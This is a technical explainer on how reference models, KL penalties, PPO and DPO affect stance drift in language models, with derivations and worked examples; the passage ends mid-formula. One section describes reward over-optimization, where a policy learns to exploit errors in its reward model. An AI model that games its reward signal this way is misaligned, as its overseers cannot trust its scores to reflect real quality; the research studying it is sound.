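# Reference-model anchoring and the choice of preference-optimization algorithm in language-model value shifts

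## What is a reference model, and what counts as a shift in values?

Preference optimization is a late stage of language-model training in which developers use comparisons between pairs of responses to make the preferred kind more likely. It usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. Many algorithms also keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, to measure or limit how far the model in training moves from it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and direct preference optimization (DPO) builds the reference model into its loss function. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) does not use one, and developers run group relative policy optimization (GRPO) both with and without one. Because the starting model already tends to answer questions about immigration or abortion in certain ways,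 the choice of algorithm could affect which of those tendencies survive.

### From pretraining to preference training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a Llama 3.1 base model asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009.

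Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment, and the good response apologizes and promises a new date. A preference pair adds a second response to the same prompt (in this example, telling the professor only that you were busy) and a label that marks the polite response as chosen and the curt one as rejected. The label doesn't include a reason, so if the two responses differ in length, tone and opinion, the model can learn any of these differences.

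PPO requires a reward model, a second network that learns from the pairs to give any response a score. Reward models are usually trained under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer A. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (RL) raises the probability of those that score well. DPO and SimPO compute their loss directly from the pairs, without a reward model, so they keep fewer models in memory. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) counts four that PPO must hold at once.

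Real pipelines vary in size and order. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 SFT examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then added a short round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Leading models now go through many such rounds.

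### Measuring distance from the reference

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response, so the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is another such distribution, whose weights stay fixed during training. It is most often the SFT model, though Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

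The standard measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × ln [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and the natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. Suppose a question about immigration has only two possible responses, one in favour and one against. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats. Suppose instead that the reference gives the favourable response a probability of only 0.1, and training raises it by the same 30 percentage points, to 0.4. The divergence is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9), or 0.311 nats. The same shift in opinion produces a KL divergence about 60% larger when it favours a response that the reference seldom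 gave.

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL (in the example with even odds, from 0.193 to 0.223), so it is not a true distance. Sources disagree on what to call the two directions. Lambert calls the formula above reverse KL, while Zeng and colleagues call it forward KL. Developers cannot sum over every possible response, so they sample responses from the policy, take the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference.

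### Three meanings of "anchor"

Discussions of anchoring conflate the starting weights, the reference term in the objective, and the limits that small or on-policy updates impose. A training run can have any of these without the others, or all three.

If a run starts from the SFT model, the policy's KL divergence from that model is zero before the first update, whatever the algorithm. In this sense, the starting weights anchor SimPO as much as PPO, but they do not pull the policy back toward the SFT model once training begins.

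A reference term does. In its PPO form, the objective is to maximize

average reward − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference)

so that a response has to earn enough extra reward to pay for the movement it requires. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference, and a smaller one leaves more room to chase reward. Wang and colleagues have this term in mind when they write that the penalty "anchors the policy to a reference model". DPO contains the reference as well, but as a ratio of probabilities inside its loss, with no separate penalty.

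The remaining kind of anchor lies in the updates. A low learning rate or a short run leaves the policy near its start under any objective. PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive for a single update to change a response's probability too much, though the comparison there is with the policy that sampled the response, not with the SFT model. On-policy training, in which the policy learns only from responses it has just produced, sets a subtler limit. If a model produces an anti-immigration answer once in a thousand tries, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward that answer. Preference pairs from another model carry no such restriction. (Much of the preference-tuning literature uses "on-policy" more loosely, Lambert warns, for responses that the SFT model wrote before preference training began.)

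The evidence for this implicit anchor is fairly good for skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their old abilities and had moved less in KL. The size of this KL shift, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports more forgetting from SFT than from reinforcement learning.

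How much a model forgets may depend on how close the training target is to its existing behaviour, rather than on the use of reinforcement learning itself. The evidence for this comes from the toy task, where Shenfeld and colleagues also ran SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model. This version forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. However, none of these experiments measured opinions, and a model's answers about the death penalty can change even if its score on a coding benchmark does not.

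### Turning a value into a number

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) supplies the definitions and the central experiment on this subject. It treats a value as a hidden position behind a model's answers and a stance as the visible position in one answer. For example, answering "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing, because the label records the stance towards immigration rather than the proposal.

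For each question, they sample five responses of at most 256 tokens. They then use another model, GPT-4o, to classify each response as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral, and normalize its probabilities for the three options to sum to one. The stance distribution is the average of these probabilities over the five responses, and then over all questions on the topic. The labels look dependable enough. Two of the researchers checked 100 by hand and agreed with 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for about 93% of 25,000 responses.

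Models with the same average support score can answer differently. A score of 0.5 could come from a model whose answers waver on every question, or from one whose answers firmly support immigration on half the questions and firmly oppose it on the rest.

Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at a later checkpoint minus its probability at an earlier one. Suppose a model's distribution on immigration goes from 0.30 support, 0.50 neutral and 0.20 oppose to 0.45 support, 0.35 neutral and 0.20 oppose. The drift magnitudes are +0.15 for support, −0.15 for neutral and zero for oppose. They always sum to zero because the probabilities at each checkpoint sum to one.

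Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in the run. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09. Their batch size and number of examples imply a run of about 6,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 500, so the stance reached that range roughly by the first checkpoint. It may have done so earlier, between the start of training and that checkpoint.

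Drift time needs to be read alongside drift magnitude. A stance that barely moves still has a highest and a lowest point, so it has a drift time. A stance that rises and then falls all the way back has a drift time but no drift magnitude.

### What a stance measure misses

Stance labels do not record the reasons a response gives. One response may reject a ban on immigration because employers need workers and another because rich countries owe refugees protection, but both get the same label. Training could therefore replace one argument with the other in every answer without changing the stance distribution.

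The measure also depends on how its questions are worded. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers switched sides in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The terms are not exact synonyms, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of these switches may be reasonable responses to a different claim. But *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that stances varied with the prompt. It covers nine models and 24 issues, and the stance stayed the same across different prompts in only 118 of the 216 model-issue combinations. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists other influences from earlier research, including answer format, label order and the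 user's apparent identity.

Asking the same questions at every checkpoint removes only part of this problem. The wording stays the same, but training might change how strongly a model reacts to loaded language such as "close the gates."

A stance distribution gives no direct evidence about how a model would act, for example as an agent that sorts visa applications. A stated position is weak evidence even about the advice a model would write. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which of ten broad values, such as security or benevolence, they would encourage when advising someone in a dilemma, then had them write the advice. On a matching score where 1 is perfect, the models reached between 0.44 and 0.48, against about 0.30 for random labels. Having the model reason in writing first lowered the score for three of the four.

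A change of style can look like a change of values if KL divergence is the only measure. Lambert compares a Tülu 3 model's answers to the same factual question before and after DPO. The information is similar, but the later answer is longer and full of bold headings and numbered lists. A model that reformatted all its answers this way would show a large KL divergence from the earlier model even if none of its opinions had changed. This matters in practice because Bhatia and colleagues find that, in two standard preference datasets, the responses in most pairs differ in style but hardly at all in stance. Style could also distort the stance measure. If training makes answers longer and puts the verdict at the end, a 256-token limit may cut off the verdict, and the remaining text will look neutral.

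Refusals are harder to separate from balanced answers, because GPT-4o is told to label any response that avoids taking a stance as neutral. A careful account of both sides and a flat refusal to discuss immigration therefore get the same label. If a model goes from 0.4 support, 0.2 neutral and 0.4 oppose to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its neutral share has risen by 0.4, but the answers that take a side still split evenly. The model may only have learned to decline more often. This could partly explain the jump of 0.38 on WildChat, since Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the dataset passes on GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral, refusal-style answers. Counting refusals separately would settle the matter. Without that count, movement between support and oppose is much better evidence of a changed position than a rise in neutral.

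A fair test of anchoring would start several runs from one SFT model, train them on the same preference pairs with different algorithms, and compare how far their stances move. If the reference term holds stances in place, PPO with a large beta should move them little, and SimPO, which has no reference term, should be able to move them furthest.

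## How does the KL penalty in PPO hold a model's stances in place?

The penalized objective that PPO maximizes has an exact solution, so we can work out its effect on a model's stances before training. The penalty keeps the reference model's balance between two stances if the reward model scores them equally, but the coefficients in published work are low enough that even a slight difference in scores can change that balance a great deal.

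### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt, and write r(y) for the reward of response y. Written out in full, the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence is

Σ policy(y) × r(y) − beta × Σ policy(y) × ln [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

Since r(y) is the same as beta × ln e^(r(y)/beta), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−beta × Σ policy(y) × ln [ policy(y) / (reference(y) × e^(r(y)/beta)) ]

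The expression under policy(y) does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one:

optimum(y) = reference(y) × e^(r(y)/beta) / Z

The objective then becomes beta × ln Z − beta × KL(policy ‖ optimum). Z depends on the reference and the rewards but not on the policy, so training can affect only the KL term. The KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short version of this proof, and Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from discrete-choice theory, which economists developed to model how people choose among options.

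Each response's weight is therefore its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller beta makes that growth steeper. An extra 0.1 of reward multiplies the weight by 1.1 when beta is 1 and by 7.4 when beta is 0.05.

Without a penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and note that even a perfect reward function would not prevent it. If the best opposing answer scored 0.001 more than the best supporting one, the unpenalized optimum would always choose the opposing one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the same outcome "preference collapse" because the policy ignores minority preferences. With a penalty, the best policy instead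 divides its probability among responses in weighted shares.

### From responses to stances

Suppose that the reward depends only on stance, so that all opposing responses to a question earn one score and all supporting responses earn another. The formula then multiplies every opposing response by the same factor, and adding those responses together gives the probability of opposing. Dividing by the probability of supporting cancels Z, and taking logarithms leaves

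ln [ optimum(oppose) / optimum(support) ] = ln [ reference(oppose) / reference(support) ] + (r_oppose − r_support) / beta

The log-odds of two responses are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The optimal policy's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in the responses' rewards divided by beta, the weight on the KL penalty.

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the trained model keeps the reference's odds for any beta above zero. This is how the penalty holds stances in place. A model that supports a proposal nine times as often as it opposes it will still do so after training, even if its tone and length change, provided that neither stance has an advantage on those features.

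The rule applies to any pair of stances, including neutral. Suppose the reference model supports a proposal 45% of the time, opposes it 45% of the time and stays neutral 10% of the time. If neutral answers earn 0.11 more reward and beta is 0.05, the optimum is 25% support, 25% oppose and 50% neutral. The model is now far more evasive, but its odds of supporting versus opposing are unchanged.

The balance between stances can still shift when their average rewards are equal. Suppose every supporting response scores 0, while half the opposing responses score 0.1 and the other half score −0.1. At a beta of 0.05, the formula multiplies the better opposing responses by 7.39 and the worse ones by 0.14, an average of 3.76. If the reference model opposes 10% of the time, the optimal policy then opposes about 29% of the time. The stance with more varied rewards gains because the exponential raises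 its best responses by much more than it lowers its worst.

### The price of changing sides

Consider an SFT model that opposes a proposal in 10% of its answers and supports it in 90%. The KL cost of reaching an even split is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.51 nats

At a beta of 0.05, the penalty for moving from 10% opposing answers to an even split is 0.026 units of reward. For the even split to be optimal, the reward has to raise the log-odds of opposing by ln 9, or 2.20, so opposing answers must score 2.20 × 0.05 = 0.11 higher than the others. Moving 40% of the answers to the higher-scoring stance then adds 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044 to the average reward, which is more than the penalty.

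A lead of 0.11 is small. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. On that scale, 0.11 is about a ninth of a standard deviation. On the unscaled Bradley–Terry model, it means labellers prefer the opposing answer 53% of the time. If they preferred it 60% of the time, the lead would be 0.41, and the optimal policy would oppose the proposal in 99.7% of its answers.

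The table shows how much more reward opposing answers need to earn to produce each of three shifts. Ziegler and colleagues used a beta of 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles, so the example's 0.05 lies between the two.

| Share of answers that oppose | KL cost | Lead at beta 0.03 | Lead at beta 0.05 | Lead at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0.51 nats | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
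| 10% to 90% | 1.76 nats | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 nats | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

These coefficients mean little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving beta.

The bottom row shows that even a very rare stance does not need a much larger lead. At a beta of 0.05, each tenfold drop in the stance's reference probability adds only about 0.12 to the required lead. Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that the penalty traps a policy within the behaviour of its reference, because the penalty on a response grows without limit as its reference probability approaches zero. The penalty does grow without limit, but only logarithmically. At the same beta, a stance that the reference takes once in a million answers would need a lead of only 0.69 to appear in half of them.

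Sampling is probably the bigger obstacle, and it limits any on-policy method. The runs in Ziegler and colleagues' study used two million responses, which would include about two examples of a one-in-a-million stance. Cha and Cho, who also describe this problem, compared small SmolLM2 models that learned preferences before distillation, a compression step that tends to remove rare behaviour, with models that learned them afterwards. The models that learned preferences afterwards ended with substantially lower reward, though either obstacle could have caused this.

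### Why real text costs more

The 0.51 nats is a minimum. The KL divergence between two models' responses is the sum of the divergence between their stance distributions and the average divergence between the texts they write given a stance. If the reward depends only on stance, the second term is zero at the optimum, however long the responses are. The stance of a 500-word essay can therefore change with a total divergence of 0.51 nats, as long as the trained model's opposing essays have the same distribution as the reference model's.

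Actual training is much less precise. Reward models also respond to length, tone and formatting, and changing any of them moves the policy further from the reference. Updates to the model's shared weights can also alter features that have nothing to do with the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that changes of this kind can increase KL without improving any score. They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one that scores highest. Picking the best of four gives a KL of 0.64 nats by their formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for comparable improvements.

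Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO with the optimal policy on a task with a known reward function, training a small language model to continue stories in a positive tone. They estimated the optimal policy by reweighting many samples from the reference model. After two million continuations, PPO's reward was still noticeably below the optimum at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap.

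In the runs with human labels, the researchers adjusted beta during training to reach a KL of 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for happy ones, each only 24 tokens long. Because the researchers chose these targets, they don't measure the least KL that a happier tone requires, but 10 nats is about twenty times the KL of the shift from 10% to 50%.

The extra penalty can protect a stance if only a change of stance incurs it. If an even split moved the policy 5 nats from the reference, the penalty at a beta of 0.05 would be 0.25. Opposing answers would then need a reward lead of more than 0.6 to break even, compared with 0.06 in the ideal case. But if training has already moved the policy several nats from the reference by improving its style, changing the stance could still add little to the penalty.

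The total KL can also hide such a change, because it is an average over prompts. Suppose 1% of the training prompts are about immigration, and on each of them the model's probability of opposing it rises from 10% to 50%. This shift can add as little as 0.005 nats to the run's KL. A developer who sees the total reach 6 nats couldn't detect the shift from that number.

### Inside a PPO update

In each round of PPO, the policy generates responses and the reward model gives each one a single score. Developers also run the reference model on the same responses to find the probability it assigns to each token.

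The penalty applies token by token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common estimate for each token is

beta × [ ln policy(token) − ln reference(token) ]

and the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response. Suppose the policy gives the word "oppose" a probability of 0.6 at some point in an answer where the reference gives it 0.2. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty for that token is 0.05 × ln 3, or 0.055. A token that the policy gives less often than the reference does earns a small bonus instead. Over a whole response the penalties add up to beta × ln [policy(y)/reference(y)], and the average of this sum over the policy's responses is beta times the KL divergence.

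PPO then estimates each token's advantage, which is positive if the token led to a better result than expected and negative if it led to a worse one. Another network, called the value model, predicts the reward still to come at each point in the response, and PPO compares these predictions with what followed. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

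The earlier example shows why this process would settle at an even split. Once the policy opposes the proposal half the time, an opposing answer gets a reward of 0.11 and a penalty of 0.05 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.08, for a net of 0.03. A supporting answer gets nothing from the reward model but receives a bonus of 0.05 × ln(0.9/0.5), also 0.03. Neither kind of answer then has an advantage, so training stops pushing the stance in either direction.

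### Why the clip is not an anchor to the reference

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch before collecting a new one, and those steps can overshoot. To prevent this, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, divide a token's current probability by the probability it had when the policy sampled it. With A for the advantage, the clipped objective averages

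min [ ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − epsilon, 1 + epsilon) × A ]

over tokens, where clip() replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Epsilon is typically 0.2. If the policy sampled a token with a probability of 0.10 and the advantage is positive, the objective improves until the probability reaches 0.12, and any further increase brings no gain. If the advantage is negative, the incentive ends at 0.08.

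The clip matters a great deal for stability. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip's epsilon set to 0.2, and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty.

PPO's clip limits how fast a stance can move, but it doesn't limit the total drift from the SFT model, because each new batch starts from wherever the last one ended. A token whose probability rises 20% per batch goes from 0.10 to more than 0.50 in nine batches. The KL penalty limits this total drift. In Gao and colleagues' runs, which all used PPO, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, and levelled off with larger penalties.

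"PPO with a KL penalty" can refer to two different methods. Schulman and colleagues tested a penalty on distance from the previous policy, which served much the same purpose as clipping. Preference training usually penalizes distance from a fixed reference model instead, and only this penalty compares the model with one that still has its starting stances.

### From KL control to reward over-optimization

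The KL penalty is older than preference training with PPO. Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 to fine-tune sequence models with rewards based on music theory, and in 2019 to train dialogue models. Later in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined it with PPO and a reward model trained on human comparisons. They intended the penalty to keep outputs varied, keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and keep story continuations coherent and on topic, not to preserve the model's opinions.

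They also found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. So in some runs they adjusted beta during training, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per step. Under this scheme, the penalty for a given change in stance varies during training. It falls whenever the policy as a whole is under its KL target, even if the stance in question has already moved a long way.

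In 2022, Korbak and colleagues gave the penalty a Bayesian interpretation. The reference model is a prior belief about which responses are good, the reward is evidence, and the optimum is the updated belief. The stance formula above has exactly this form, since it adds a term for the evidence to the prior log-odds. Their interpretation also separates choosing a target from training the model to reach it. A model's stances can change because the optimum has different stances from the reference model, or because PPO has missed the optimum. A larger beta directly addresses only the first cause.

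The main practical case for staying near the reference is reward over-optimization, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward model. Gao and colleagues measured it later in 2022. They had a large "gold" reward model take the place of human labellers and label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. For PPO, it followed the curve

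gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. One of their best-of-n examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy's favourite was "A sponge". With a hundred, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored higher and the gold model much lower.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, the gold score at a given KL stayed the same. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, much as stopping it early would. They warned that this finding could be sensitive to the training settings, and they used a coefficient of zero in all their other PPO runs. If the finding holds more generally, a short run without a penalty could stay as close to the SFT model as a long run with one, although they measured rewards and not stances.

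*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Over-optimization therefore does not require a separate reward model.

A change of stance is a different problem from over-optimization. A reward model might match its labellers' preferences perfectly and still score one side of a contested question 0.11 higher. The trained model's stance would then shift without any fall in the gold score, because the labellers preferred the new answers. Gao and colleagues' experiment could not detect such a shift as a problem, since it treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition.

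More recent work clarifies the difference between the two problems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy should move from its reference model, measured in KL divergence, given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model. In the paper's theory, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that number, so a hundredfold increase in data adds only about 4.6 nats. Gains in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predictions, but the experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of responses, not PPO.

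Even so, budgets of this size leave a lot of room for stances to change. If only 1% of possible responses were relevant to any given prompt, the formula would put the budget for 300,000 comparisons at about 8 nats. Going from 10% opposition to 90% takes at least 1.76 nats. A developer could therefore choose a sensible limit to avoid over-optimization and still allow a complete reversal on immigration if the reward model slightly favoured the other side. For the same reason, the stance drift that Bhatia and colleagues measured under PPO reflects their reward model's preferences as well as the strength of the penalty.

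## How does DPO tie a model to its reference without an explicit penalty?

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and never computes a KL divergence. It uses the reference model only through one number per pair, the reference margin, which the loss subtracts from the policy's margin. This subtraction makes it hard for training to reverse the reference model's strong rankings. It does much less to limit how far the policy moves from the reference overall, because the loss covers only the two responses in each pair.

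### From the penalized optimum to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the optimum of PPO's penalized objective, which multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/beta) and divides by Z. They solved that formula for the reward:

r(y) = beta × ln [ optimum(y) / reference(y) ] + beta × ln Z

Rearranged this way, the formula gives the reward for which a policy would be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues call beta × ln [policy(y)/reference(y)] the policy's implicit reward. They prove that it can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

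The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and developers never have to compute that impractically large sum. With the policy in training in place of the optimum, the probability that people prefer the chosen response becomes

sigma( beta × ln [ policy(chosen) / reference(chosen) ] − beta × ln [ policy(rejected) / reference(rejected) ] )

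where sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset. Training therefore looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels.

The formula contains four log-probabilities. Grouping them by model instead of by response gives

loss = −ln sigma( beta × [ policy margin − reference margin ] )

Each margin is that model's log-probability of the chosen response minus its log-probability of the rejected one. The reference model is frozen, so its margin is a fixed offset for each pair, and developers can calculate it once before training. This offset is the reference model's only contribution to the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as entering the loss implicitly through the reference model.

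The derivation assumes that the responses in the pairs came from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. If the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest making a reference by fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses. This reference is fitted to the dataset, so it may not represent the values the model had before this fine-tuning.

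### Every pair starts with the same weight

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−beta × sigma( −beta × [ policy margin − reference margin ] ) × gradient of the policy margin

The sigma factor is the pair's weight, which sets how strongly the update pushes the two responses apart. If training starts from the reference model, the two margins are equal at the first step. The weight is then one half for every pair, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, whichever response is more probable under the reference model.

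Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats, so the reference margin is −20. The policy starts at the same margin. The table shows the pair's weight as training raises the policy's margin, both for DPO and for the same loss without the reference term.

| Policy margin | DPO loss | DPO weight | Weight without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
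| −10 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

By the time the policy gives the preferred and rejected responses the same probability, the DPO loss has already fallen by more than four fifths and the gradient weight has fallen to 0.12. Without the reference term, the weight would still be 0.50 at that point.

Now take a pair on which the reference model favours the chosen response by 20 nats. DPO also gives this pair an initial weight of 0.50, while the loss without the reference would give it only 0.12. DPO therefore pushes as hard to widen an existing lead as to close a gap. If both pairs gain 20 nats, their margins go from −20 and 20 to 0 and 40, so they still differ by 40 nats. Like the KL penalty at PPO's optimum, DPO adds to the reference model's log-odds rather than replacing them.

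A margin of 20 nats is a probability ratio of almost 500 million to one, but it is ordinary for whole responses because small differences add up over hundreds of tokens. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured reference margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of about 47 nats. Length alone can create a large margin. If tokens average a log-probability of −1, a response 20 tokens longer than another starts 20 nats behind, whatever opinion it expresses.

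### How seldom DPO flips a ranking

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They tested four preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, on pairs with several human ratings each. The models ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised this to between 53% and 54%, so length explains part of the failure. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning, did no better than the others, so the low scores are not specific to DPO.

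Chen and colleagues then tracked how models ranked 1,000 training pairs during DPO. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three random seeds for each model. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the reduction in loss came from pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

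Their flip condition explains how the loss can fall so far without correcting the order. Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

loss ≤ −ln sigma(beta × c)

When beta is 0.1, the loss on a pair with c = 20 nats must fall to 0.13 or less, which matches the table. For a pair with c = 50 nats, it must fall to 0.007 or less, about a hundredth of the starting loss.

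These are small models by current standards, and Chen and colleagues trained them on a single dataset. The flip condition follows from algebra, so it holds for a model of any size. How often training satisfies it depends on the data, the learning rate and the length of the run.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference margin by a factor between 0 and 2, where 0 removed it and 1 gave ordinary DPO, and trained a Pythia 2.8B model at each of nine settings. Models with better ranking accuracy won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 when their weights were still near the starting weights, but fewer when their weights had moved further. A model can therefore fit the labels more closely and still write worse answers. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found that removing the sigma weight could make the model's text degenerate.

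### Premature satisfaction

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine the pairs that DPO leaves in the wrong order. They call a pair "pessimistic" if the reference model favours the rejected response. The weight on such a pair shrinks as soon as the policy's margin exceeds the reference's, even while the policy still favours the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction".

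A better reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Among three versions of Llama-3-8B compared on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, even one already trained with SimPO was pessimistic on about 45% of the pairs.

Their remedy, a clipped loss, replaces a negative reference margin with zero and leaves positive margins unchanged. They trained Llama-3-8B from one SFT checkpoint with DPO and with the clipped loss, keeping the data, learning rate and beta the same. The clipped version ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, against 55.9% for DPO, and won 55.9% of direct comparisons between the two models' answers. Few experiments isolate the reference term this well. However, clipping also raises the weight on pessimistic pairs from the first step, so those pairs receive more training overall.

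Premature satisfaction probably isn't the whole reason for DPO's low score in this run. Beta was 0.01, so a pair with a reference margin of −20 still has a weight of 0.45 when the policy gives both responses equal probability. The weight could have fallen substantially only on pairs with margins of a hundred nats or more. The run also lasted one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, and such small updates could have left many rankings unchanged even without the reference term.

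Yuan and colleagues also note that clipping does harm when the label is wrong and the reference model correctly ranks the other response higher, because removing the reference then strengthens the error. On a contested question, there may be no right label. Clipping would then let the preference data override the SFT model wherever the two disagree, and would keep the reference term only where they agree.

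### When the optimum keeps the reference's ranking

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that DPO and the penalized objective are equivalent only under a condition. It requires, for every pair,

reference margin > −(reward of chosen − reward of rejected) / beta

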